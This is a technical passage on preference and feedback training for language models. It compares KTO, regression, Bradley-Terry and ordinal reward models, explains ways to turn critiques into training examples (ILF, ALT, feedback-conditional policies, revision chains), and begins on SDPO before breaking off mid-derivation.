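KTO's loss flattens far from the reference point. Its slope is about 0.2 when $r - z_0$ is 1, but only 0.0025 when it is 6. This limits the damage from a mislabeled answer, but it also means that KTO does little to correct a bad answer that the policy already strongly favors.

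Ethayarajh and colleagues report that KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters, even though they made its labels by splitting preference pairs into one good and one bad answer. KTO could also match DPO with up to 90% fewer good examples. If a product collects 1,000 good labels and 9,000 bad ones, setting $\lambda_D$ to nine times $\lambda_U$ gives both groups equal total weight. Ethayarajh and colleagues found no loss that was best everywhere, and their models are now old, so KTO's main advantage is that it accepts data DPO can't use. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) adopted it for that reason, and *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) builds on it for code.

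Developers with a full rating scale must choose a cutoff before using KTO. On the 0–4 scale, they might count 3 and 4 as good and 0 and 1 as bad, and drop the 2s. The policy then does not learn that a 4 is better than a 3.

### Regression reward models

A regression reward model keeps the whole scale. It outputs one number per quality, and training minimizes the squared error against the ratings:

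$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = \sum_k \big(r_k(x, y) - s_k\big)^2$$

If annotators rate an answer 2 for correctness and the reward model predicts 2.6, the squared error adds 0.36 to the loss. The policy then trains on the predicted scores with PPO, GRPO or a similar algorithm.

Because the model learns from anchored scores, a prediction of 3 means "mostly helpful" on HelpSteer2's scale, regardless of how other answers score. A developer can keep every answer above 3, or notice that all ten answers to a prompt are poor. Scores from a Bradley-Terry model can't be used for either purpose. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues found that their best Bradley-Terry model produced scores from −33.5 to 2.7, and that an answer scoring −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse of its pair.

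When the model predicts several qualities, the developer must also combine them into one reward. The easiest solution is to predict only helpfulness, which scored 93.0% on RewardBench in the same experiments. Predicting all five qualities and combining them with tuned weights scored 92.4%.

### What turning ratings into pairs loses

Standard preference methods need pairs, so it is tempting to convert. These five prompts show what happens, with two rated answers each:

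| Prompt | First answer | Second answer | Resulting pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | First is better |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | First is better |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | First is better |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | None |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | None |

Converting the ten ratings to pairwise preferences leaves three identical labels. These labels no longer show that both answers to prompt 2 are poor, or that the gap in prompt 3 is four times the gap in prompt 1. Prompts 4 and 5 drop out, although one has two excellent answers and the other has two useless ones.

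Converting ratings into pairs also misses differences that a direct comparison would find. In HelpSteer2, about 27% of pairs have equal helpfulness scores. When Wang and colleagues asked annotators to compare the answers directly, the annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of those tied pairs. Converting helpfulness scores into preferences therefore loses a usable preference on about 12% of all prompts.

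The team also measured the effect on a trained policy by running DPO on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct twice, once with converted ratings and once with the collected preferences. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with its own, the original model scored 38.1. Training on the collected preferences raised this to 40.4, while training on the converted ratings lowered it to 32.6. On Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests, both runs scored below the original model's 55.7, with 52.8 for the collected preferences and 47.7 for the converted ratings. These results date from 2024 and cover one model, but they are a good reason not to convert ratings when a method can use them directly.

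### Regression against Bradley-Terry

HelpSteer2-Preference was also the first comparison of the two kinds of reward model on the same prompts and answers, with each kind trained on labels collected for it. Annotators rated how strongly they preferred an answer, from 1 (slightly better) to 3 (much better). Ordinary Bradley-Terry training does not use that number, so Wang and colleagues also tried a scaled version that multiplies each pair's loss by it. In the earlier example, where A scored 2.0 and B scored 1.0, the loss was 0.313. If the judge had called A much better, the scaled loss would be three times that, or 0.94. If the scores were also reversed, it would be 3.94.

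| Reward model, built on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | RewardBench (%) |
|---|---|
| Regression, five qualities | 92.4 |
| Regression, helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Bradley-Terry, ordinary | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, scaled by strength | 92.7 |
| Regression first, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |
| The same, with extrapolated weights | 94.1 |

The last row uses ExPO, which moves the model's weights further in the direction they changed between the regression stage and the Bradley-Terry stage. The resulting model led the RewardBench leaderboard in October 2024.

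Regression and scaled Bradley-Terry perform about equally well. A score near 93% on about 3,000 tasks has a standard error of roughly half a point, and the team reported whichever of several checkpoints scored highest on RewardBench itself. The gain from combining the two methods is more believable, because running the same second stage on converted ratings gave no improvement (92.9%). The direct preferences therefore seem to have added something that the ratings lacked.

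Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) got a very different result in a much larger comparison, *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*. They trained both kinds of reward model from each of 40 chat models with up to 10.3 billion parameters, using the same two datasets. Regression scored higher for 37 of the 40, and its average lead across all 40 was 13 points.

They note that the gap is smaller for stronger models and suggest that it could close at 70 billion parameters. Their published scores don't support this well. Averaged by size, they are:

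| Size of base model | Models | Regression | Bradley-Terry | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 billion | 12 | 66.2 | 61.0 | 5.2 |
| 3 to 6 billion | 7 | 77.6 | 60.7 | 16.9 |
| Over 6 billion | 21 | 80.4 | 64.1 | 16.3 |

Regression improves steadily with model size, while Bradley-Terry barely improves, so the gap between them is smallest for the smallest models. Bradley-Terry is slightly ahead for Qwen2.5-0.5B. The gap is widest for the largest model, Falcon3-10B, where regression scores 85.9 and Bradley-Terry 57.7. This trend may change between 10 and 70 billion parameters, but nothing in the results up to 10 billion suggests that it will.

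Excluding ties is another possible cause of the difference between the studies. The preference dataset leaves out pairs with no clear winner, and together with the disagreement filter this removes about a third of the training prompts, which regression keeps. But the 70B comparison used the same reduced dataset and found no large gap, so the missing pairs can't explain the difference on their own. Losing them might still hurt small models more than large ones.

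Failed training runs seem more likely to me than either explanation.

In RewardBench's Chat category, a model only has to choose between a good answer and a bad one, and even the weakest regression model chose correctly 84.6% of the time. The regression version of Falcon3-10B scored 95.5%, so a model that size can learn the task, but the Bradley-Terry version scored 53.1%, close to guessing. Ahrabian and colleagues report much more overfitting and instability with Bradley-Terry.

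Training length may have contributed. The regression models made two passes over about 20,300 rated answers, while the Bradley-Terry models made one pass over 6,766 pairs. At the study's batch size of 64, that is roughly 630 updates for regression and 106 for Bradley-Terry, and the first 20 of each were a warm-up. The 70B recipe had the same imbalance, so this explanation holds only if smaller models need the extra updates more. A direct test would train regression on only the answers in those 6,766 pairs, for the same number of updates.

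Until someone runs that test, regression is the safer first choice for a small reward model when ratings are available. Developers who have only preference data should check the model's accuracy on a few easy pairs before blaming the labels for a poor result.

### Ordinal reward models

Squared error treats the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 3 to 4, though the first may separate useless answers from poor ones and the second good answers from excellent ones. It also hides disagreement among annotators. If half of them give an answer 0 and half give it 4, the prediction that minimizes squared error is 2, even though nobody chose that score.

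An ordinal model uses only the order of the scores. One common form predicts, for each score $k$ above the lowest, the probability that the rating is at least $k$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ord}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{4} \Big[\mathbb{1}(s \ge k)\log P(s \ge k) + \mathbb{1}(s < k)\log\big(1 - P(s \ge k)\big)\Big]$$

For the divided annotators, all four probabilities would be 0.5, which shows a split between the extremes and not a consensus on 2.

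*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) applies a similar idea to preference pairs. Its reward model assigns a probability to each score from 1 to 9, using the language model's own probabilities for those digits. Training then maximizes the probability that the chosen answer $y_c$ scores higher than the rejected answer $y_r$:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sum_{s=1}^{9} p(s \mid x, y_c) \sum_{t < s} p(t \mid x, y_r)$$

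If the chosen answer is equally likely to score 7 or 8, and the rejected one 6 or 7, the chosen answer wins in three of the four combinations and ties in the other, so its probability of winning is 0.75. In the paper, the reward is the mean of each distribution, which is 7.5 for the chosen answer and 6.5 for the rejected one. Using the single most likely score instead cut accuracy by 8.7 to 17.5 points, mainly because it produced so many ties.

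On the same 32-billion-parameter model, this loss beat the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss by 1.1 to 2.1 points. It barely beat a Bradley-Terry loss with a margin, scoring 64.3 against 64.2 on a role-play test, and 68.1 against 67.9 with more training data.

Preference pairs alone do not define what a score of 7 means, so the paper also tests labeling answers as good, normal or bad and training the model towards scores of 7–9, 4–6 or 1–3 for them. This cut the 32B model's calibration error, the typical gap between its confidence and its accuracy, from 10.6% to 5.2%. Accuracy rose by 1.1 to 2.1 points on a benchmark of answers with checkable correctness but fell on RewardBench for all four model sizes. The paper attributes the drop to noise in its labels, which came from an AI model with light manual correction. Finer manual labels improved results on role-play.

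None of the main comparisons includes a regression model trained on human ratings of the same answers. A developer who already has ratings can therefore start with regression, and try an ordinal model if annotators often disagree or if the product depends on a quality threshold.

### How ratings go wrong

**Drifting scales.** Annotators may become stricter as they see better answers, or more lenient as they tire. The simplest check is to mix the same 50 answers into the queue every few weeks. If their average rating rises from 2.0 to 2.6, the annotators have become more lenient, and the developer can correct the later ratings as they would a lenient annotator's.

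Unless annotators re-rate some of the same answers over time, a change in their standards can look like an improvement in the answers, or hide one. The average helpfulness rating rose only from 2.79 in HelpSteer to 2.87 in HelpSteer2, even though stronger models wrote the newer answers. Annotators may have raised their standards, or the new prompts may have been harder, but it's impossible to tell which from the averages alone.

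Ratings for some qualities bunch at the top of the scale. In HelpSteer2, coherence averages 3.64 out of 4, so most answers get the highest score. A reward model can then look accurate while learning nothing. One that predicts 3.64 for every answer has a mean squared error of only 0.42, while predicting the average helpfulness score every time gives 1.61. Developers should compare the model's error on each quality with that of a constant prediction. If the model barely does better, they can write stricter definitions of the top scores, collect weaker answers, or stop rating that quality.

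Correctness and helpfulness have a correlation of 0.943 in HelpSteer2, so either score predicts about 89% of the variation in the other. Wang and colleagues suggest that when nearly every answer is coherent, helpfulness depends on whether the facts are right. Annotators may also form one overall impression and record it as both scores. Including a few test answers, such as a correct reply to the wrong question, can show which explanation is right. If annotators rate such a reply high on both qualities or low on both, they are not judging the qualities separately, and adding the two scores would count one judgment twice.

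Averaging ratings of different qualities can hide trade-offs. If training raises clarity by 0.8 points and lowers correctness by 0.5, the average of the two rises by 0.15, so the developer's chart shows an improvement while users get more wrong answers. Plotting each quality separately reveals the drop in correctness. To prevent it, the developer can reward clarity only when correctness meets a minimum score.

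Even a good average may not suit any particular user, since some want detail and others want a quick answer. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) uses the qualities rated separately in HelpSteer2 to define several targets and tests whether models can adjust to each one. This requires the individual scores, so they are worth storing even when training uses a single number.

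## Turning critiques into training examples

A reward model can train on a rating directly, but a critique has to become a training example first. There are three main ways to do this, and they build different examples from the same comment. For answer B, the version of `largest` that fails on lists of negative numbers, the examples look like this:

| Method | Input during training | What training makes more likely |
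|---|---|---|
| Imitating revisions | The request | The corrected function |
| Conditioning on the critique | The request and "Wrong for lists of negative numbers" | Answer B |
| Preferring revisions | The request | The corrected function, relative to answer B |

Conditioning seems to teach the model to write a bug, but the model learns to write it only when the prompt contains that complaint. In use, the developer puts praise in the prompt instead. (RLTF and SDPO, which use text feedback inside reinforcement learning, work differently again.)

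### What makes a critique usable

A usable critique identifies the fault, shows where it is, and suggests a change. The earlier comment on B, to start `best` from the first element instead of 0, does all three. "This could be more robust" is also true of B, but a reviser could respond by adding a type check and leave the bug in place.

Good critiques are slow to write. In *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*, Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) paid annotators to explain what was wrong with a failing program and then repair it. Each sample averaged 27 minutes and cost $23. InstructGPT's comments were much cheaper but less reliable, and averaged 24 words against the annotators' 69. In a sample of 50 InstructGPT comments, all on programs that had failed their tests, 14% identified nothing to fix and 8% were irrelevant to the program.

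Limiting each comment to one fault also helps. The repair model in the same study succeeded less often when a comment covered more bugs. This may be because programs with several bugs are harder to fix anyway, but splitting the comments takes little effort.

### Imitating revisions

Imitation learning from Language Feedback (ILF) turns each critique into an ordinary fine-tuning example. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, describe a procedure with five steps:

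1. The model answers a request. Here it writes answer B.
2. A person writes a critique of the answer.
3. A model reads the request, the answer and the critique, and writes several revisions.
4. A selector picks the revision that best follows the critique.
5. The developer fine-tunes the original model to produce that revision from the request alone.

Suppose step 3 gives four revisions of B:

| Revision | Change to B | Follows the critique? | Returns −2 for `[-5, -2, -9]`? |
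|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `best = nums[0]` | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | `best = float("-inf")` | Partly | Yes |
| 3 | `return max(nums)` replaces the whole body | No | Yes |
| 4 | `best = -1` | No | No |

For summaries, the selector is a language model that answers yes or no to a question such as whether the new text incorporates the feedback. Each revision's score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". A good selector would choose revision 1. For code, Chen and colleagues ran unit tests and picked at random among the programs that passed, so revisions 1, 2 and 3 would be equally likely to be chosen.

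If $y^*$ is the selected revision and $x$ is the request, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ILF}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(y^* \mid x)\big]$$

The training example leaves out the critique and answer B because the model won't have either when the next user asks. If the model currently gives `nums[0]` on line 2 a probability of 30%, that choice adds $-\ln 0.3$, or 1.20, to the loss, and training raises the probability. The wrong choice, `0`, becomes less likely only because the probabilities must add up to 1, since nothing in the example marks it as a mistake.

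The paper derives this loss from a more careful one that weights every revision by its quality and by how likely the procedure was to produce it. Nobody can compute that likelihood, so the derivation treats it as constant. It then puts all the weight on the top-scoring revision, which means the selector's mistakes go directly into the training set.

Evaluators preferred the selector's choice to a randomly chosen revision only 56% of the time, with a standard error of 3 points. Choosing the longest revision did better, at 65%. Scheurer and colleagues reasonably treated length as a trick specific to this task and kept the selector, but the result suggests that their evaluators liked longer summaries.

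### What ILF achieved

Scheurer and colleagues collected critiques of 5,000 summaries of Reddit posts. A version of GPT-3 trained with FeedME wrote the summaries. OpenAI did not allow outsiders to fine-tune that version, so the researchers fine-tuned the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 instead. Evaluators compared each model's summaries with human-written ones.

| Model | Preferred to the human summary |
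|---|---|
| FeedME model, no further training | 22.5% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FeedME's unrevised summaries | 27.3% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on human summaries | 28.9% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on revisions (ILF) | 31.3% |
| ILF, with a reward model choosing the best of 64 summaries | 50.8% |

ILF beat the FeedME model by 8.8 points, but training on the unrevised summaries already gained 4.8. Revision accounts for the other 4.0 points, with a standard error of about 2.4 if the two estimates are independent, so the evidence that revision helped is suggestive but not conclusive. Choosing the best of 64 FeedME summaries with a reward model trained on pairwise preferences beat every fine-tuned model, though it took far more computation at each use. The last row, from a separate evaluation, suggests that the system learned different things from critiques and preferences.

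The data and human evaluations cost $40,000. With only 100 critiques, ILF did worse than the untouched FeedME model.

The version for code used far less data. Chen and colleagues used CodeGen-Mono 6.1B, an open model for Python, and MBPP, a set of 974 short programming tasks with three tests each. They chose tasks on which all 30 of the model's attempts had failed, so there were no correct answers to imitate. They first trained a copy of the model to repair programs, using 44 examples, each with a wrong program, a critique and a human repair. Given critiques for 128 further tasks, this copy produced at least one passing program for 61% of them. They then trained the final model on 78 of these passing programs, one per repaired task.

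| CodeGen-Mono 6.1B, fine-tuned on | One attempt passes | At least one of ten passes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 26% | 59% |
| MBPP's own solutions | 22% | 63% |
| Repairs by InstructGPT, from its own critiques | 25% | 59% |
| Human repairs | 33% | 68% |
| Model repairs from human critiques (ILF) | 36% | 68% |

Fine-tuning on MBPP's own solutions lowered the first-attempt pass rate, even though those solutions were correct. Chen and colleagues suggest that repaired programs are easier to learn from because they stay close to what the model already writes. ILF's 3-point lead over fine-tuning on human repairs means little, because a pass rate measured on 100 tasks can have a standard error of nearly 5 points. Its 10-point gain over the model before fine-tuning is more convincing.

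The paper's total of 122 critiques, 44 for the repair model and 78 for the final one, excludes another 50 that were written but led to no passing repair. At $23 each, a price that also covered a human repair, all 172 would cost about $4,000.

Both studies are now dated. In a 2023 test that asked models to delete specified words from a sentence, only the 175-billion-parameter models succeeded at all often, and they did so less than 40% of the time. Three years later, Qwen3-8B, when given feedback, fixed most of the errors that Don-Yehiya and colleagues had planted. Small models can now do the rewriting, but this doesn't show whether ILF would still improve a modern model's first attempts.

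### Conditioning on the critique

ILF discards the critique after the revision, while *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* keeps it in the prompt. Its method, ALT, uses the same loss as SteerLM, with text in place of numeric scores.

The developer samples answers, collects feedback on each, and trains the model to reproduce every answer given its feedback, so no reviser is needed. In the next round, the developer samples answers with the best feedback, such as "Excellent", in the prompt and repeats the process.

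ALT's successful runs did not use critiques in the usual sense. For summaries, the researchers scored each answer with a reward model and translated the scores into five labels from "Horrible" to "Excellent", so the feedback was a rating written in words. GPT-4 preferred the resulting summaries to those of a PPO-trained model exactly half the time, although ALT used 19,000 training prompts and PPO used 116,000. However, ALT sampled 96 summaries for each prompt, so it was less efficient than the prompt counts suggest.

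The paper also claims that ALT reduces toxic language by 62% compared with PPO. The PPO figure came from earlier work, and the Google service used to score toxicity had changed since then. When the researchers rescored another baseline, Quark, on the newer version, its toxicity fell from 0.196 to 0.148, though the model was the same. PPO's score would probably have fallen too. ALT still does well against the rescored Quark, with a 45% reduction in toxicity.

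Training on free-form critiques of the summaries, written by GPT-3.5, did not improve the model, and GPT-4 preferred the trained model to PPO only 33% of the time. The paper suggests this was likely because GPT-3.5 sometimes gave contradictory comments on the same summary.

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback without Scalar Rewards*, had more success with a similar method, the feedback-conditional policy. Its first stage is offline. A reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ writes answers, a critic comments on them, and training maximizes

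$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x),\; f \sim p(\cdot \mid x, y)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, f)\big]$$

where $p(f \mid x, y)$ is the probability that the critic gives comment $f$ on answer $y$. With enough data, the model that maximizes this matches the true distribution of answers given a comment, which by Bayes' rule is

$$P(y \mid x, f) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, p(f \mid x, y)}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, p(f \mid x, y')}$$

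This is a posterior. The reference model supplies the prior probability of each answer, and the comment is the evidence. Suppose the reference model writes A 30% of the time and B 70%. The critic calls A "correct and clear" in 90% of cases, and says the same of B in 20%, when it misses the bug. Then the probability of A given "correct and clear" is

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.2} \approx 0.66$$

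Putting "correct and clear" in the prompt therefore raises the share of correct functions from 30% to 66%. If the critic missed every bug, the share would stay at 30%.

In the second, online stage, the model writes new answers with praise in the prompt, the critic comments on them, and the model trains on the new comments. In the example, A starts this round at 66% instead of 30%, and the same calculation raises it to about 90%. Each round applies the critic's judgment again, including its errors.

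Luo and colleagues also show that the posterior for a positive comment is the policy that maximizes $\log p(f \mid x, y)$ minus a KL penalty. This is the usual preference-training objective, with $\log p(f \mid x, y)$ as the scalar reward, but nobody has to compute that reward because training needs only samples of the critic's comments.

They tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-5-nano as the critic:

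| Training | Mathematics, average of five benchmarks | General reasoning, average of three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers only | 30.4% | 44.6% |
| Feedback-conditional policy, offline | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| GRPO | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers, then GRPO | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Feedback-conditional policy, offline then online | 38.7% | 47.8% |

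The full method roughly ties with the best scalar methods. It leads by 0.3 points in mathematics, but that average includes two AIME competitions of 30 problems each, and a single problem changes the score on either one by more than 0.3 points.

GRPO trained on numeric scores from the same critic, which makes the comparison fair but narrow. It shows that GPT-5-nano's written comments were about as useful as its scores, but not that comments can match a reward based on checking the final answer, which is the obvious choice for mathematics. The method also relied on scores and answer checking more than the paper's title suggests. The researchers chose one correct and one incorrect answer per prompt for the offline stage, and used the critic's scores to decide which comments counted as positive.

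The model learned to respond to the comments. On 500 mathematics problems, it scored 68.5% with a positive comment in the prompt and 17.1% with a negative one. The comments were mostly broad verdicts, such as "Correct and clear", and so were ALT's labels. Neither study therefore shows that conditioning can make use of a critique as specific as "line 2 should start from the first element". A developer with detailed critiques should probably use them to write revisions.

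### Preferring revisions

ILF trains on the revision and ignores the original answer. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) uses both. Annotators highlight the passages they like or dislike in an answer and give a reason for each, usually by ticking boxes such as "too wordy" or "factually wrong". The model that wrote the answer then fixes the disliked passages one at a time, from left to right. Each revised version becomes the preferred answer in a pair with the version before it.

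Suppose answer B ended with the sentence "This works for any list", and an annotator marked both `best = 0` and that sentence. The chain would be:

| Version | Change | Preference pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Answer B and the sentence | None |
| 1 | Line 2 becomes `best = nums[0]` | Version 1 over version 0 |
| 2 | The sentence becomes "This works for any non-empty list" | Version 2 over version 1 |

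The first pair differs only on the faulty line, unlike the original comparison of A and B.

The study tested highlighting on long answers about documents, such as news articles and restaurant reviews, and warns that it may not suit code. Annotators marked an average of 4.7 disliked passages per answer, and 277 answers gave 1,303 training pairs. Highlighting and comparing two answers took them 455 seconds, only 9% longer than comparing alone. They probably spent most of that time reading.

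The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in several ways and had people compare the results. They report the comparisons as Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

| Training data | Elo from human judges |
|---|---|
| None | 1383 |
| Final revisions, supervised fine-tuning | 1377 |
| Ordinary A/B preferences | 1465 |
| First edit over original | 1525 |
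| Final revision over original | 1612 |
| Every edit over the version before it | 1634 |

The full chains beat ordinary preferences by 169 points, which means winning about 73% of the time. The 95% interval for that gap runs from 4 to 247 points because there were only 263 comparisons on 40 prompts, so it is fairly certain that the chains are better, but not by how much. Their lead over simple pairs of final and original answers could easily be due to chance, so most of the benefit is available without storing the intermediate steps.

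The preference models built on revisions started from the fine-tuned model in the second row, while the A/B model started from the original Llama. That probably made little difference, because the two starting models scored almost the same.

The second row also raises doubts about ILF. Supervised fine-tuning on the final revisions, essentially ILF's last step, gained nothing here, but training on pairs with the same revisions preferred and the original answers rejected gained more than 200 points. This is one small experiment, but keeping the original answers takes no extra work, so any developer who collects revisions should try both methods.

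The two sides of each pair are nearly identical, which can make them hard to train on. CH-Wang and colleagues found that DPO could fail completely on stepwise edits, so they used APO-down, a related loss designed for closely matched pairs.

### Revisions that ignore the critique

All revision methods assume that the reviser does what the critique asks. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption under favorable conditions. A model attempted a problem, and if it failed, GPT-4.1 mini saw the correct answer and explained the mistake without revealing the answer. The model then tried again, up to ten times in all. The researchers compared the model's final accuracy with an estimate of its accuracy if it had followed all the feedback.

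Detailed feedback helped a great deal. Llama 4 Maverick solved 22 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME with it, compared with 14 when the only feedback was that the answer was wrong. But every model stayed below its estimated ceiling, and on AIME even the best ones finished 15 to 25 points short. On multiple-choice questions, models often returned to the same one or two options after feedback that those were wrong, although eliminating them would have led to the answer.

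Jiang and colleagues classified the problems that two versions of Claude 3.7 never solved. They attributed 63% to 100% of these failures, depending on the model and task, to the model's failure to use clear and accurate feedback, and most of the rest to poor feedback. The 100% figure includes AIME, where only a few problems were left unsolved. A model can fail to use feedback because it doesn't understand it or because it can't carry it out. On multiplication with altered arithmetic rules, where no model scored above 20%, the models may have understood the comments but been unable to do the arithmetic.

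The researchers found no link with the model's confidence, its familiarity with the topic or the length of the reasoning. They narrowed the gap by sampling 25 new answers and rejecting any that repeated an earlier mistake, but did not close it. The models they tested are now old. In an experiment by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash used feedback to fix nearly all the planted errors, though those were easier than competition mathematics.

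A model trained on revisions may learn to imitate failed ones. In Scheurer and colleagues' summaries, a randomly chosen revision addressed the critique's main point 49.6% of the time and a selected one 57.4%. If the training set was similar, over 40% of the examples used for ILF training still had the main fault.

Developers should therefore measure this rate before training. They can run the tests for code, and for other text they can have people check whether each of 100 sampled revisions fixed the fault named in its critique. Discarding the failed revisions is sensible, but it also removes the hardest faults from the training set, as happened with 39% of Chen and colleagues' tasks. The failed revisions are good candidates for human repair.

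### A local comment applied everywhere

A model can also learn too much from a critique. "Start from the first element" is good advice for `largest` and bad advice for a function that adds up a list:

```
1  def total(nums):
2      result = nums[0]
3      for n in nums:
4          result += n
5      return result
```

This counts the first element twice and returns 19 for `[3, 8, 5]` instead of 16. *RLVF* (2024), a paper on learning from verbal feedback, calls this problem overgeneralization. The problem is easy to miss because a test set of functions like `largest` would show only improvement.

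Luo and colleagues had a similar problem with comments on length. When the positive comments in their prompts included praise for concise answers, the model's answers became shorter with each round and training became unstable. A preference for brevity that was reasonable for some answers had spread to all of them. Removing the comments about length fixed this.

A developer can detect overgeneralization by testing the model on three sets of prompts before and after training. The first set contains requests where the critique applies, such as finding the smallest number in a list. The second contains similar requests where it doesn't apply, such as adding or counting, and the third contains unrelated requests. If the pass rate rises from 60% to 90% on the first set but falls from 95% to 80% on the second, the model has learned the change but not when to make it.

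The easiest way to prevent this is to ask annotators to state the scope of each comment, for example "when looking for a maximum or minimum, start from the first element". The developer can also add some of the similar requests to the training set, with the model's original correct answers as targets.

### Revisions that owe little to the critique

A strong model can often improve an answer without a critique. Scheurer and colleagues tested this by asking a model to revise summaries with and without critiques, then asking people to compare the revisions with the originals.

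| Summary | Preferred to the original | Addresses the critique's main point |
|---|---|---|
| Revision without the critique | 59.4% | 30.8% |
| Revision with the critique | 63.9% | 49.6% |
| Revision with the critique, best of five | 69.1% | 57.4% |
| Written by a person from scratch | Not given | 74.0% |

The critique clearly helped the model fix the fault the annotator had in mind. Its effect on overall quality is less certain, since the gain of 4.5 points has a standard error of about 2.9 if the estimates are independent. Choosing the best of five revisions added about as much. In the last row, people who wrote their own summaries without consulting the critique covered its main point more often than the model that was given it.

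The problem grows as the rewriting model gets stronger. Without feedback, Gemini 3 Flash fixed most of the errors that Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted, while Qwen3-8B fixed fewer than half, so most of Gemini's successful revisions would have happened anyway. Chen and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT often repaired programs correctly even when its own critique was wrong. If training on such repairs improves a model, the improvement comes from the stronger model's ability to program.

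Shuffling the critiques is a useful check on whether a model uses their content. Before training CodeGen to make repairs, Chen and colleagues gave it critiques written for other programs. The share of tasks with a correct repair in ten attempts fell from 13.8% to 4.0%, which shows that the model was using what the critiques said. The check should also include a version with no critique, because an irrelevant one may distract a model that could have fixed the program alone.

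Better revisions still do not guarantee better first attempts. The main comparisons in both ILF studies and the comparison of revision chains all lack a model trained on revisions made without critiques. In the study by CH-Wang and colleagues, Llama rewrote its own answers, so no stronger model helped, but it might have improved them without the highlighted passages.

A developer can test whether the critiques help with only some extra computing. The same rewriting model should produce three sets of revisions, one using the real critiques, one using shuffled critiques and one using none. Each set needs the same number of samples and the same selector. The selector must not see the critiques, because the real ones would then influence the choice in every set. The developer then trains a model on each set and compares their first attempts on new requests. If the model trained without critiques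 does as well as the others, the money for annotators would be better spent on more samples or a stronger rewriting model.

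## Reinforcement learning from text feedback

ILF fine-tunes on a fixed dataset built from critiques collected once, whereas reinforcement learning collects new feedback in each round. The model writes answers, a program or a judge comments on them, and training updates the model before the next batch, so the comments concern mistakes that the model still makes.

Text feedback is available only during training, so the method has to use comments on individual answers to train a policy that performs better on prompts without comments.

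### First and second attempts

The obvious method is to train on conversations. The model writes answer B, gets the message "expected -2, got 0", and tries again. Training maximizes the total reward over all $H$ attempts, while the user mostly cares about the first:

$$J_{\text{multi}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{h=0}^{H-1} r_h\Big], \qquad J_{\text{first}} = \mathbb{E}[r_0]$$

If the model gets `largest` right 30% of the time and repairs half of its failures after an error message, it succeeds within two attempts 65% of the time. Training could raise that to 100% by perfecting the repairs, while first attempts still succeed only 30% of the time. Rewarding a repair makes `nums[0]` more likely when the error message is in the prompt. Any improvement without the message has to come indirectly, through shared weights.

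*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared GRPO on single attempts with GRPO on two-attempt conversations with critiques, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On Knights and Knaves, a puzzle about truth-tellers and liars, single-attempt training reached 37.3%, while two-attempt training reached 35.2% on first attempts. On a shortest-path puzzle the two were level, at 38.5% and 38.4%. Training with critiques may have failed to improve first attempts partly because most of the paper's runs ended a conversation as soon as an answer was right. If the objective sums rewards over only the attempts made, immediate success and success after a critique both earn 1, so the objective does not favor immediate success.

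Multi-turn training can still improve first attempts, though not reliably. On Binary Matrix, a grid puzzle in the same study, training on conversations raised first-attempt accuracy to 95.0%, compared with 12.5% for training on single attempts. *Progress-SQL* (2026) trained a model to write database queries with diagnostic messages between attempts, then tested it on single attempts without messages. Accuracy rose as the training conversations grew from one attempt to four, but fell with longer ones.

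### SDPO: scoring the original answer again

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, avoid the second attempt altogether. Their method, SDPO (Self-Distillation Policy Optimization), puts the feedback $f$ in the model's prompt and has the model recompute the probability of every token in the answer it already wrote. The model with the feedback is the self-teacher, and the same model without it is the student. Training pulls the student's next-token probabilities towards the self-teacher's:

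$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SDPO}} = \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\big\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before position $t$. Training treats the self-teacher's probabilities as constants, because otherwise it could also lower the loss by teaching the model to ignore the feedback.

At one position, write $p_v$ for the student's probability of token $v$ and $q_v$ for the self-teacher's. The gradient of the divergence is

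$$\nabla \sum_v p_v \log\frac{p_v}{q_v} = \sum_v p_v \log\frac{p_v}{q_v}\,\nabla \log p_v + \sum_v p_v \nabla \log p_v$$

The last sum is the gradient of $\sum_v p_v$, which always equals 1, so it is zero. Training moves against the gradient and therefore pushes each token's log-probability in proportion to

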